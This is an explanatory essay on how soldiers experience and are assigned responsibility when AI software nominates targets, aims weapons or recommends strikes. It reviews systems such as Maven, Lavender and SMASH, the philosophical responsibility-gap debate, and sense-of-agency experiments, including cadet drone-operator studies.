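# How human operators attribute credit and blame in AI-guided lethal action

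## What does it mean to take or shed responsibility for an AI-guided strike?

An AI-guided strike is a military attack in which software helps find, choose or hit the target, while a person still approves the attack or pulls the trigger. Much of this software is decision support systems, which give a person processed information or a recommendation but leave the decision to that person. Armed forces that use it insist that people remain in charge. Defense One (2026) reported in March that US Defense Department policy requires humans to select all targets. That same month, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military AI, opens with that quotation (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

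Making the final decision about a strike is different from being responsible for the result. An officer who approves a target after a glance at a screen has made a decision, but may still feel like a bystander. The officer may also take all the blame in the newspapers without ever facing a court, or get a medal if the target turns out to be the right one. Taking responsibility for a strike means accepting that one has to answer for it, while shedding responsibility means feeling, or persuading others, that someone or something else has to.

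### From detection to weapon release

When a drone's camera picks up a lorry on a road near a front line, an analyst has to notice it and work out, by comparing the video with intercepted calls or older imagery, whether the lorry carries ammunition or furniture. If it looks like a lawful target, the analyst nominates it for attack. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, then weighs the military gain against the likely harm to civilians and either approves the attack or holds it back. Someone picks an aircraft and a munition. A crew tracks the lorry and keeps the sight on it, and somebody presses a button. Planned campaigns involve more staff. In Defense One's outline of the American process, a plans staff turns a database of targets into a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders for flying units.

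Software can take over work in nominating the target, recommending attack or restraint, aiming the weapon, and timing the shot. How much it does at each step is the level of automation, which ranges from showing information to recommending an action to acting by itself. When software nominates the target, the analyst does not have to search for it, and so loses much of the first-hand knowledge of why this lorry was chosen and not the one behind it. A recommendation may reach the commander before the commander has started thinking about the decision. Help with aiming replaces a human skill. Help with timing weakens the last physical link between a person and the effect, because the weapon can fire at a different moment from when the person pulls the trigger.

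The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, nominates targets and recommends ways to hit them. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select one, see which weapons are in the area and compare them by factors such as time to strike. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, and a component called AI Asset Tasking Recommender matches weapons to them. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile account, quotes an official who demonstrated the software and described moving a detection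 to the targeting stage as "left click, right click, left click".

In these descriptions, Maven recommends the means of attack. Public accounts of fielded systems contain much less about advice on whether to attack at all, which experimenters test by having a program tell a cadet to fire or hold. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, cite Athena AI as a program that can distinguish legitimate targets from objects protected by the laws of war. It is the nearest real example of such advice, because a warning that a building is a hospital amounts to advice to hold fire.

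Maven is well past the trial stage. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or roughly 340 a day. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives an official estimate that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which is an established program with its own regular funding, by the end of the fiscal year.

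Lavender, an Israeli system, is the best-known example of software that nominates people as targets, and how it works is disputed. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The Lieber Institute at West Point classes it as a decision support system and cites the magazine's figure of at least 37,000 potential targets in the first six weeks of the war. The investigation relied on anonymous officers, some of whom described checks lasting seconds, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

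The Israel Defense Forces reject the account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that being listed there is never enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A sister tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for the analyst to examine. Both sides therefore agree that software narrows the set of possible targets and that a person is involved afterwards, but they disagree about how much that person does. Much of the IDF's statement sets out what its procedures require and forbid, which is weak evidence of what tired officers did in the autumn of 2023, and the rival evidence comes from people whom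 outsiders cannot question. The IDF still describes both tools in the present tense and says it intends to keep using such technology.

SMASH, a family of rifle sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, combines aiming and timing. The sight draws a box around a possible target, the shooter locks on with a switch on the front of the rifle, and the weapon fires only when the aim is right, including the lead that a moving target needs (Wasserbly, 2022, *Smart Shooter awarded contract for new SMASH 2000L rifle-mounted fire control*). Descriptions differ on how the timing works. Forces News reports that on the British Army's version, the trigger stays blocked until the optic has calculated a firing solution. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*, the system itself "releases a round only when a hit is highly probable".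 The difference matters because with a blocked trigger the shooter still makes the last movement, within a window that the software opens, whereas if the shooter squeezes first and the system holds the round until the aim is right, the squeeze is a kind of permission and the software sets the moment of firing.

SMASH is also in wide use. The Jerusalem Post reported thousands of sights across the US services and, in September 2026, a three-year American contract worth up to $150 million. Armies buy it mainly to shoot down small drones, so most of its shots kill nobody. Schogol (2026) noted in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, citing the company's own announcement, that it also works on ground targets.

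A computerized rifle sight raises questions of credit as much as blame. TWZ's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones* reproduces a post in which a British brigade boasted that its medics and signallers, who seldom use their rifles, were shooting "with an accuracy that they have never achieved before". The medic chose the target and pulled the trigger, but most of the shot's accuracy came from the sight.

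### Four senses of responsibility

Walker-Munro and Assaad offer a hypothetical case that shows how much the word "responsibility" has to cover. A pilot works with uncrewed sensor drones, whose software assesses a convoy as a military target, and the pilot attacks it. An investigation later finds that the convoy carried refugees and that the drones had misread their sensor data.

The pilot caused the deaths in the sense that they would not have happened without the pilot's action. In the same sense, the faulty assessment and whoever sent the aircraft up that morning also caused them. Causing a death does not imply fault, since even a broken valve can cause one.

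How responsible the pilot feels is a separate, psychological fact. Felt responsibility means how responsible a person says they are for a decision or its outcome. It can far exceed the person's fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and will feel something that no bystander feels. Felt responsibility can also fall short of fault, as when a careless person feels little responsibility for what they did.

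Attributed blame is the blame that other people assign, such as relatives of the dead, the press, a superior officer, or a survey participant. They may direct it at the pilot, the drones, or the air force that bought them. Legal liability depends on what a court can establish under a particular rule. Civil liability usually leads to compensation or a court order, and criminal liability to punishment, often prison. Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that in human-machine teams, the details of who did what with whom should determine which kind of liability applies. A person can also be liable for what others did. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, for example, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished.

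In real cases, the four do not always occur together. In 1981 a hydraulic robot arm killed Kenji Urada, a worker who was doing maintenance on it with the power still on. The machine was the immediate cause of death, but blame fell on Urada for breaking the safety protocol, and, according to Walker-Munro and Assaad, nobody faced charges. A pilot in the refugee case might likewise feel guilty without being prosecuted, or go to prison without feeling any guilt.

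### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Whether the pilot deserves blame is a further question. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if they had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Having control means that the outcome depended on their choice and that they could have chosen otherwise. Praise has similar conditions, so a person earns little credit for a good result they neither controlled nor foresaw.

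Both conditions come in degrees, and experts disagree about how much control is enough. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by van Diggelen and colleagues of how soldiers, philosophers and engineers understand "meaningful human control" of weapons. The experts agreed that systems and operators need moral sensitivity, but disagreed about what autonomy is and how much initiative a system may take.

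When software nominates the target, knowledge is the condition for responsibility that fails most easily. During the war with Iran, American forces accidentally struck a girls' school. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of the military base next door until someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. An officer working from an old record could have had full control of that strike without knowing what the building was. Whether that ignorance excuses the officer depends on whether there was time, and a duty, to check. Defense One took the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than humans can validate it, but one strike is weak evidence for that, and an outdated record can also mislead people who work slowly.

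Ben Daniel (2026), in the opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes the point about speed much further. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. He argues that when targets come by the thousand and approvals take seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is dying or why. This is a sound argument about knowledge if the approvals did take seconds, but the totals alone cannot establish that. A large staff could have had time to examine some 430 targets a day, so judging the claim requires knowing how many approvers there were and how many minutes each had.

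Some philosophers think that machines can leave nobody who meets the two conditions. Andreas Matthias argued this in 2004, in the article that named the responsibility gap. He reasoned that the maker or operator of a machine is ordinarily responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns changes its own rules of behaviour during use, so after a while neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machines over which they "could not have sufficient control" (quoted in Walker-Munro and Assaad). On this view, when such a machine causes harm that warrants blame, nobody meets the conditions for deserving it.

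Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their wish to surrender, and considered who could be blamed. The programmers built a system that was meant to make choices they could not foresee, and they may have warned the buyer about this. The commander's orders influenced what the aircraft attacked but did not determine it. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

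The main reply to this argument is that the control that matters is over the decision to send out the weapon, which people make knowing it is unpredictable. If they tested it badly, or used it where mistakes were likely and grave, they were reckless or negligent, and both are long-established grounds for blame. Sparrow had considered a version of this reply, in which a commander might accept the risk of using a robot just as officers who fire long-range artillery accept responsibility for shells that go astray. He answered that the comparison weakens as the machine gains autonomy, because a stray shell does not select another target.

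The reply refutes the claim that nobody could ever be to blame, but it is weaker when everyone took care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Its defenders then have to call the deaths an accident for which no one deserves blame, and add that such accidents happened in war long before software. This position is defensible, but it is unlikely to comfort the victims' relatives.

When a person approves a strike, there is always someone who said yes. Walker-Munro and Assaad deny that this does much to solve the problem of responsibility, writing that a human in the loop "is no safeguard against failure". They are right at least that signing an approval does not give a person the knowledge or control that would make blame fair. An approver who could not have checked the recommendation is in nearly the same position as Sparrow's commander, except that the approver signed off on the strike.

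### Measuring the feeling of control and responsibility

Philosophical conditions for responsibility are hard to test in an experiment, so psychologists study a related concept, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an event by one's own action. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) call a reliable sense of agency essential for attributing causal, moral and legal responsibility, and warn that losing it could make people less morally engaged in what they do. Researchers who study machines and agency mostly use two measures, one indirect and one direct.

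The indirect measure is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between one's own deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. Suppose a person presses a key and a tone follows 500 milliseconds later. Asked how long the gap was, the person answers 380 milliseconds. The binding is the true interval minus the estimate:

500 ms − 380 ms = 120 ms

A single figure of this kind means little because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so experimenters compare conditions. If a machine presses the key and the same person estimates 470 milliseconds, the shortening is only 30 milliseconds. That is 90 milliseconds less than when the person pressed the key, and experimenters attribute the difference to the person's own action. Researchers dispute whether this difference reflects agency or only the belief that one event caused another.

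In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied the method to a simulated flight instead of simple key presses and tones. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised the flight. When another plane appeared on the route, they or the autopilot chose a new heading, and in most conditions the participant pressed a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message indicated whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

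As the level of automation changed, participants' longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84. Berberian and colleagues took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. The support is fair but limited, because each person's correlation rested on only four points, one for each autopilot setting. The correlation shows that both measures respond to automation, but it is much weaker evidence that one can stand in for the other. Automation also made no reliable difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, so an experiment that finds no change in binding may have used the wrong interval.

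Binding does not depend on what people are willing to say about themselves, so it is useful for testing whether a design, such as a sight that times the shot, weakens the experienced link between act and effect. It is nearly useless for judging how much blame someone deserves. It does not show whether the person knew who was in the building. A soldier who shoots an armed enemy and one who shoots a prisoner could produce the same 120 milliseconds of binding. An officer who approves a list of names without reading it may show hardly any binding and deserve a great deal of blame.

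Experimenters can measure felt responsibility directly by asking people to rate it. On a scale from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible), zero is the midpoint, so a rating of −20 means somewhat less than middling responsibility. Because zero does not mean no responsibility, a rating of 60 does not mean twice as much responsibility as 30. But if ratings fall from 60 to 30 when an AI joins the task, the same people are claiming less responsibility in answer to the same question.

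A rating comes closer to the moral question than binding does, because the person can consider what they knew, what they intended and how much choice they had. But training and self-interest can affect the answer too. Officers are trained to say that they take responsibility, so a cadet may move the slider to the top because that is what an officer does, while someone hoping to avoid trouble has a motive to move it down. A person's sense of responsibility may also be mistaken. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which players of a difficult game with delayed responses felt more in control when the computer ignored their incorrect commands than when it carried out every command. Ratings from different people also don't have to add up to a fixed total. A commander and an operator can both answer 100 for the same strike, or both answer −100, and the scale can't show which of them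 is right.

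## What happens to the feeling of control when a machine aims or times the action?

When a computerized sight takes over the aiming or timing, the shot may feel different to the shooter, even though the shooter still decides whether to fire. Researchers have studied such effects in harmless tasks, mostly with computer mice, joysticks and touchscreens, and the results are mixed. Some kinds of help barely reduce people's feeling of control, and some even increase it.

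### Removing the work one step at a time

Berberian and colleagues used a flight simulator with four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the display proposed the heading, and the participant set and engaged it. At the third, the software also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the software did everything, and the participant watched for a green light showing that the heading was engaged.

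Binding and ratings both fell with each increase in automation. The three lower levels are the most useful to compare because participants pressed the same button and waited through the same delays, so only the work before the press differed. When participants just confirmed the software's heading, they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre than when they had worked it out themselves. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does seeing whether the result matches the intention. If that is right, having a person press the final button does not restore the sense of agency lost when software does the earlier work.

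The ratings are less surprising than the time estimates. Participants did less at each level and reported doing less, so the ratings may be accurate.

### Help with aiming

The closest experiment to machine-assisted aiming used a computer mouse. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, had 24 people move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target of their choice on the left or right. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after they hit the target, and they estimated the delay. A program pulled the cursor towards the nearer target, with the strength of the pull set at 0, 3, 6 or 9. At 3 and 6, which the researchers called mild and medium help, the program assisted only while the person was moving the mouse. At 9, once the cursor had left the starting area, it moved to the target even if the person stopped moving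 the mouse.

Participants lost some of their sense of agency between mild and medium help. They underestimated the delay by an average of 16.8 milliseconds without help and 16.3 with mild help, but overestimated it by 9.9 with medium help. With the strongest help they overestimated it by 4.5 milliseconds, which was not reliably different from the result with medium help. Their comments suggested that they had noticed the mild help, so awareness of assistance was apparently not enough to weaken binding. Coyle and colleagues proposed that a computer may be able to help up to a tipping point without the user losing the sense of having acted.

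The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The test across all four levels barely reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), and the 26-millisecond shift is small compared with the standard deviation between people, which was 70 to 86 milliseconds. The experiment also had no settings between 3 and 6, and those numbers apply only to this program. Coyle and colleagues didn't ask people to rate their control, so the finding depends entirely on binding.

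In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved and changed width unpredictably, somewhat like tracking a moving target through a sight. They were not told that the computer was reducing their tracking error by a fixed percentage. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how far the cursor had been under their control and how well they had done.

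When the computer removed 33% of the tracking error, people felt more in control than with no help. At 66%, the feeling had levelled off. When the computer did all the tracking and ignored the joystick, people felt less in control than with no help, although they thought they were performing better than at any other setting. Ueda and colleagues then tested settings from 80% to 95% in a second experiment with 30 new participants, and placed the start of the decline above 90%.

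Ueda's participants could easily have mistaken the computer's accuracy for their own, since the cursor mostly went where they pushed it and nobody had mentioned any help. This is only part of the explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and others in which assistance raised felt control even after the experimenters had explained it. Success itself seems to increase the feeling of control. A British brigade's pride in its medics' shooting with a computerized sight is consistent with this, though being proud of a score is different from feeling in control.

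### Help with timing

Researchers have studied timing with electrical muscle stimulation, in which electrodes on the skin deliver a short pulse that contracts the muscle underneath. A pulse at the right moment makes a person's finger tap sooner than they could have tapped it themselves. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested how much sooner the tap could come before people stopped feeling that it was theirs.

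Twelve people tapped a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On each of 50 trials, a device stimulated the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after, while vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. After each tap, participants gave a rating from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Without stimulation, they took 267 milliseconds on average to react.

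When the pulse came together with the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating was 6.81, but by then it saved no time. The interesting cases lie in between. Where the device brought the tap forward by up to 80 milliseconds, ratings averaged 5.13, and at a lead of 160 milliseconds they had fallen to 1.89. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Written so that agency (A) falls as the lead in milliseconds (g) grows, it is:

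A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

This gives 0.79 for no lead, 0.49 for 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for 160. Kasahara and colleagues recommended a lead of 80 milliseconds as the best compromise between speed and agency. That is the halfway point of the curve, where an average person is about as close to "I did not do it" as to "I did it", so the average person does not feel fully in charge at that lead. Participants also differed from one another. One switched sharply from claiming the taps to disowning them, with a halfway point of 128 milliseconds, while another's ratings fell gradually, and that participant reported not always being confident in the answers.

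In a second experiment with 12 new people, the pulse always came 160 milliseconds after the target in the conditions that matter here. Participants who had relaxed the hand on instruction rated the resulting tap 1.1 on average. When they were also trying to tap, they gave significantly higher ratings for the same pulse at the same moment, though still lower than when they tapped on their own and felt only a tingle (6.4). The machine's movement felt like their own only if they were about to make it anyway. This agrees with older findings, reviewed by Pagliari and colleagues, that people report becoming aware of starting a movement some 80 to 200 milliseconds before it happens. A push that arrives 80 milliseconds early would then reach a person who already feels they have begun to move.

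Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no choice to make. *Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) added one. Fifteen people saw two colour words printed in the wrong colours, such as "BLUE" in red, and had to touch the correct one with the hand on that side. The device moved one of their hands, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. When it moved the hand they had not chosen, their feeling of having acted depended on whether they or the device touched first. When it moved the hand they had chosen, they felt more strongly that the touch was their own if the answer was correct, even when the pulse was timed identically.

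People feel least in control when the machine acts after they have decided not to. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told 12 people to tap when a green light came on and to keep still when it was red. When a device stimulated their finger at a preset moment, whatever the colour, participants rated their agency at an average of 3.5 out of 7 on green trials and 1.5 on red ones, where they rarely managed to resist it. One participant reported that they had stopped paying attention.

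Tanaka and colleagues compared this with a device that reads the muscle's electrical activity and stimulates the muscle only after the person starts to contract it. Ratings rose to 5.3 on green trials and 6.1 on red. In a simpler test without red lights, people were still about 23 milliseconds faster with the device than without it. The device sometimes fired by mistake, and people responded correctly on only 89% of trials, but having a machine finish a movement they had started felt very different to them from having it act on a guess about what they wanted.

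A machine can also act without moving the person's body or responding to their timing. In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped independently of the key, and the experimenters had told participants that such trials would occur. In half of these trials the circle flashed white at the moment of the keypress. The flash had no effect on when the circle stopped, yet people felt more strongly that they had stopped it. A weapon's designer could therefore strengthen users' feeling of control without giving them more control.

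### When ratings fall and binding grows

Binding and ratings fell together in the flight simulator, but *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) found that they moved in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed the space bar to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if it turned red they lost the maximum. A tone marked the keypress, and after a delay the circle turned green. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

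In some blocks participants worked alone. In others they had a partner called Bobby, a simple program shown as a smiling emoji, which could also stop the circle. Bobby acted on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was close to its full size. The analysis covered only the trials in which the participant stopped the circle, so their action was the same with or without Bobby.

Among the 123 people analyzed in the first experiment, the average control rating fell from 68.7 when they worked alone to 63.5 when they worked with Bobby. Binding became stronger, as people reproduced 98% of the true delay alone and 91% with Bobby, or about 784 and 728 milliseconds for an 800-millisecond delay. In a second experiment with 102 people, the average rating fell from 71.6 to 62.0, and reproduced delays fell from 89% to 84% of the true delay.

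The evidence that control ratings fell is much stronger than the evidence that binding grew. Le and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, and treated values above 3 as support. The two experiments together gave a Bayes factor of more than 1,000 for the ratings but only 3 for binding, for which the first experiment alone gave 2.31. The second experiment also had a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. Control ratings there (69.7) were close to those for working alone, so the fall in ratings clearly depended on the partner's ability to act. Binding did not differ reliably between the watching and acting conditions, which weakens the claim that the partner's ability to act made it grow.

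Le and colleagues explain the split between binding and ratings, if it is real, by how much choice people had. When alone, people had to press or lose the maximum, whereas with Bobby they could also leave the job to someone else, and earlier experiments found stronger binding when people had more options. In the flight simulator, by contrast, each step of automation removed a decision, so on this account the two experiments do not conflict. Binding would depend on how much choice people had about pressing, and the rating would depend on their share in the outcome, which shrinks whenever someone else might have produced it.

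It is less clear what counts as somebody else. Le and colleagues describe work by Ciardo and others in which a robot partner lowered people's feeling of control and a mechanical pump did not. The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* reports lower ratings of control whether people believed their partner was a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. Operators probably see a rifle sight as more like the pump, and software that recommends targets in fluent sentences as more like the robot.

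### What does intentional binding measure?

The original argument for using binding to measure the sense of agency came from comparing voluntary with involuntary movement. According to Coyle and colleagues, binding appeared when people chose to press a key, but when something else moved the finger, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain, the press and the tone that followed tended to seem further apart than they were. The same movement had opposite effects depending on whether the person intended it, which looked like good evidence that intention caused the binding. In 2012, Coyle and colleagues described a scientific consensus that binding was a robust measure of the sense of agency.

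Researchers no longer agree on that explanation. The main rival is that binding comes from seeing two events as cause and effect. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the researchers involved, sets out the idea that the brain pulls together in space and time any sensations it takes to have a common cause. A deliberate keypress is an obvious cause of a tone, so it produces binding, but so would anything else that looked like a cause. On this view, the delay in the flight simulator seemed longer under automation because the link between the press and the manoeuvre seemed weaker. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* attributes the result partly to a change in how people perceive causes.

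Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tested the rival explanation in virtual reality. They compared events with and without an intentional action, matching the timing and position of what participants perceived, and found binding of the same size in both. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence in favour of the existence of ‘intentional’ binding*, compared three about equally predictable triggers: a movement the participant made, a movement imposed on the participant, and an external event such as a light or sound. They found no evidence that binding is specifically intentional. In the 2024 journal version, they blame the long dispute mainly on earlier experiments whose conditions differed in other ways that can also shorten perceived time.

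Defenders of the measure have two replies. The first is that the critical result may not be reliable. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality study, and Le and colleagues cite their findings as contrary to those of Suzuki and colleagues. The second is that causation produces some binding but intention adds more. If so, an experimenter who keeps the causal link constant and varies only the person's part can still attribute the difference in binding to agency. Le and colleagues take this position, citing work by Scott and by Borhani, and included a condition in which people watched the circle stop by itself. But they conclude that binding reflects how strongly people represent the causal link between action and effect, which brings them much closer to the critics' view.

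Attention could also distort the estimates. Some experiments measure binding by having people read the time of an event off a small rotating clock. Cornelio Martinez, Maggioni and colleagues note in *Beyond the Libet clock* that this method requires high visual attention. Estimating a delay is easier to combine with another task, but busy people may track time differently from idle ones, and automation changes how busy people are. In the flight simulator, those who only watched had little to do except wait for the message, so their longer estimates might reflect spare attention. Le and colleagues rejected mental load as an explanation of their own result because an earlier study by Howard and others had found that heavier load weakens binding, whereas binding in their experiment had grown. The earlier finding also counts against explaining the flight simulator result by mental load, since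 binding there was strongest when people had the most to do. But neither Le and colleagues' experiment nor the flight simulator experiment measured attention directly.

The critics have the better case that binding alone cannot prove that someone felt in control, because people show binding without intending anything. It is still unclear whether intention adds to the effect. Using binding to study machines calls for particular caution. In another experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 18 people produced a beep by pressing a button or tapping their own arm. In both cases they chose when to act, and the beep followed after exactly 250 milliseconds. Binding was 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the arm. Coyle and colleagues took the difference as a greater sense of agency with the arm tap, but the tap gave people extra sensations and no obvious extra control.

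Binding may be unrelated to ratings of control when the partner is a computer. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding was related to felt agency when pairs of people shared a device, but not when a person shared it with a computer. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) notes that binding also occurs for actions that people merely observe. So when the two measures disagree in an experiment, the rating is the better guide to how much control people felt, even though pressures may have shaped their answers.

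### A sight that picks the moment of firing

Nobody in these experiments fired a weapon. The closest task was in a demonstration at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, which used muscle stimulation on people trying to hit a baseball with a toy gun. None of the studies tested armed users of a sight that chooses when to fire, so what follows about such sights is inference.

The 80-millisecond figure does not apply to a sight that holds the round, because muscle stimulation makes the action happen before the person would have acted, while the sight makes the shot happen after the squeeze. The sight is more like Tanaka and colleagues' muscle-reading device, because it does nothing until the shooter has started to act. That suggests the shooter would keep most of the feeling of having fired. But the muscle-reading device responded in about 0.3 milliseconds, and a sight has to wait until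 the weapon and the target line up. The longer the wait, the more the shooter resembles someone pressing a brake key that does not determine when the circle stops. Pagliari and colleagues point out that people can feel they have initiated an action while lacking effective control over its course, and this may be the best description of squeezing a trigger and waiting.

A sight that blocks the trigger instead should reduce the feeling of control less, since the shot follows the squeeze at once. Being able to cancel the shot by releasing the trigger may matter as much as squeezing it, because the shooter can still change their mind when a child steps into view. If the sight fires even after the shooter lets go, the shooter is in the position of the people who saw a red light and felt their finger tap, whose ratings were among the lowest in any of these studies.

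Hits would probably feel more like the shooter's own work than misses, as correct answers did for Tajima's participants. A click or a light at the moment of the squeeze would probably also strengthen the feeling, even though it wouldn't change who controls the shot. Practice could change all of this. The laboratory participants spent about an hour with an unfamiliar device, while a soldier may fire thousands of rounds through the same sight and come to treat its delay as part of the rifle.

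An experiment on a firing range could test these predictions by varying the delay between squeeze and shot and asking shooters to rate their feeling of control each time. Binding would be hard to use there because the squeeze, the shot and the impact are separate events, and it is not obvious which interval the shooter should estimate. Kasahara and colleagues similarly avoided binding because they could not tell whether it would attach to the device's tap or to the person's own push just afterwards. Also, if the result of *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* holds, a shooter who is certain that the squeeze leads to the shot might show strong binding while feeling that the sight did the shooting.

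## Do soldiers feel less responsible when an AI advises them to attack?

Unlike software that only aims a weapon, software that recommends an attack is involved in the decision to fire. A team from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and universities in Lille and Ghent has run three experiments on how such advice affects people's sense of responsibility. Military participants played drone operators on a computer, and in all three experiments they reported feeling less responsible when a machine helped them decide. Either they were avoiding responsibility, or they were correctly reporting that they had less control.

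### A thousand allies on a radar screen

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot experiment with 31 third- and fourth-year cadets who had some knowledge of the law of armed conflict. Each cadet viewed a 50-by-50 grid representing a radar display. A hundred grey cells each represented ten allied soldiers, and on two-thirds of trials a white cell marked an enemy. The cadet had 15 seconds to choose whether to attack or hold fire, then pressed a second key to confirm or change the choice.

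Holding fire cost five allied lives, because the enemy would carry on fighting. Attacking killed the enemy but could also kill allies nearby. Allies in the cells next to the enemy had a 0.50 chance of dying, and the chance fell by 0.10 with each cell of distance, down to 0.10 at the fifth. Suppose 20 allies are three cells away, where the risk is 0.30:

Expected deaths from attacking: 20 × 0.30 = 6

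Expected deaths from holding fire: 5

Holding fire results in one fewer death on average, so the system advises against the attack. With only 10 allies at the same distance, attacking would result in an average of three deaths, and the system would advise it.

Each block of the experiment contained 15 of these morally hard trials, 15 trials with an enemy but no allies in danger, and 15 with no enemy. The amount of help differed between blocks. In the block with the least help, the computer drew only a blue ring around the danger area when the cadet clicked on the enemy. In another block, it added a yellow-to-red colour scale for the risk of allied losses. In the block with the most help, cadets saw a yes-or-no recommendation instead of the scale, and nobody told them how the computer arrived at it.

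After each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with only the ring, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The risk scale and the recommendation each lowered the rating by a statistically significant amount. The difference between those two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the pilot does not establish that telling people what to do lowers felt responsibility more than showing them the risk. Even with recommendations, the average rating was far above the scale's midpoint of 0, which means the average cadet still reported feeling a good deal of responsibility.

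The system recommended holding fire as often as it recommended attacking. The hard trials covered every combination of 10, 20 or 30 allies with the five levels of risk. Attacking had lower expected losses in seven of the 15 combinations, holding fire did in another seven, and the two were equal with 10 allies at a risk of 0.50. Cadets gave one rating for the whole block, which included advice to attack, advice to hold fire, and 30 trials in which the right answer was obvious. The pilot therefore measured the effect of getting advice, and cannot show whether advice to attack has a special effect.

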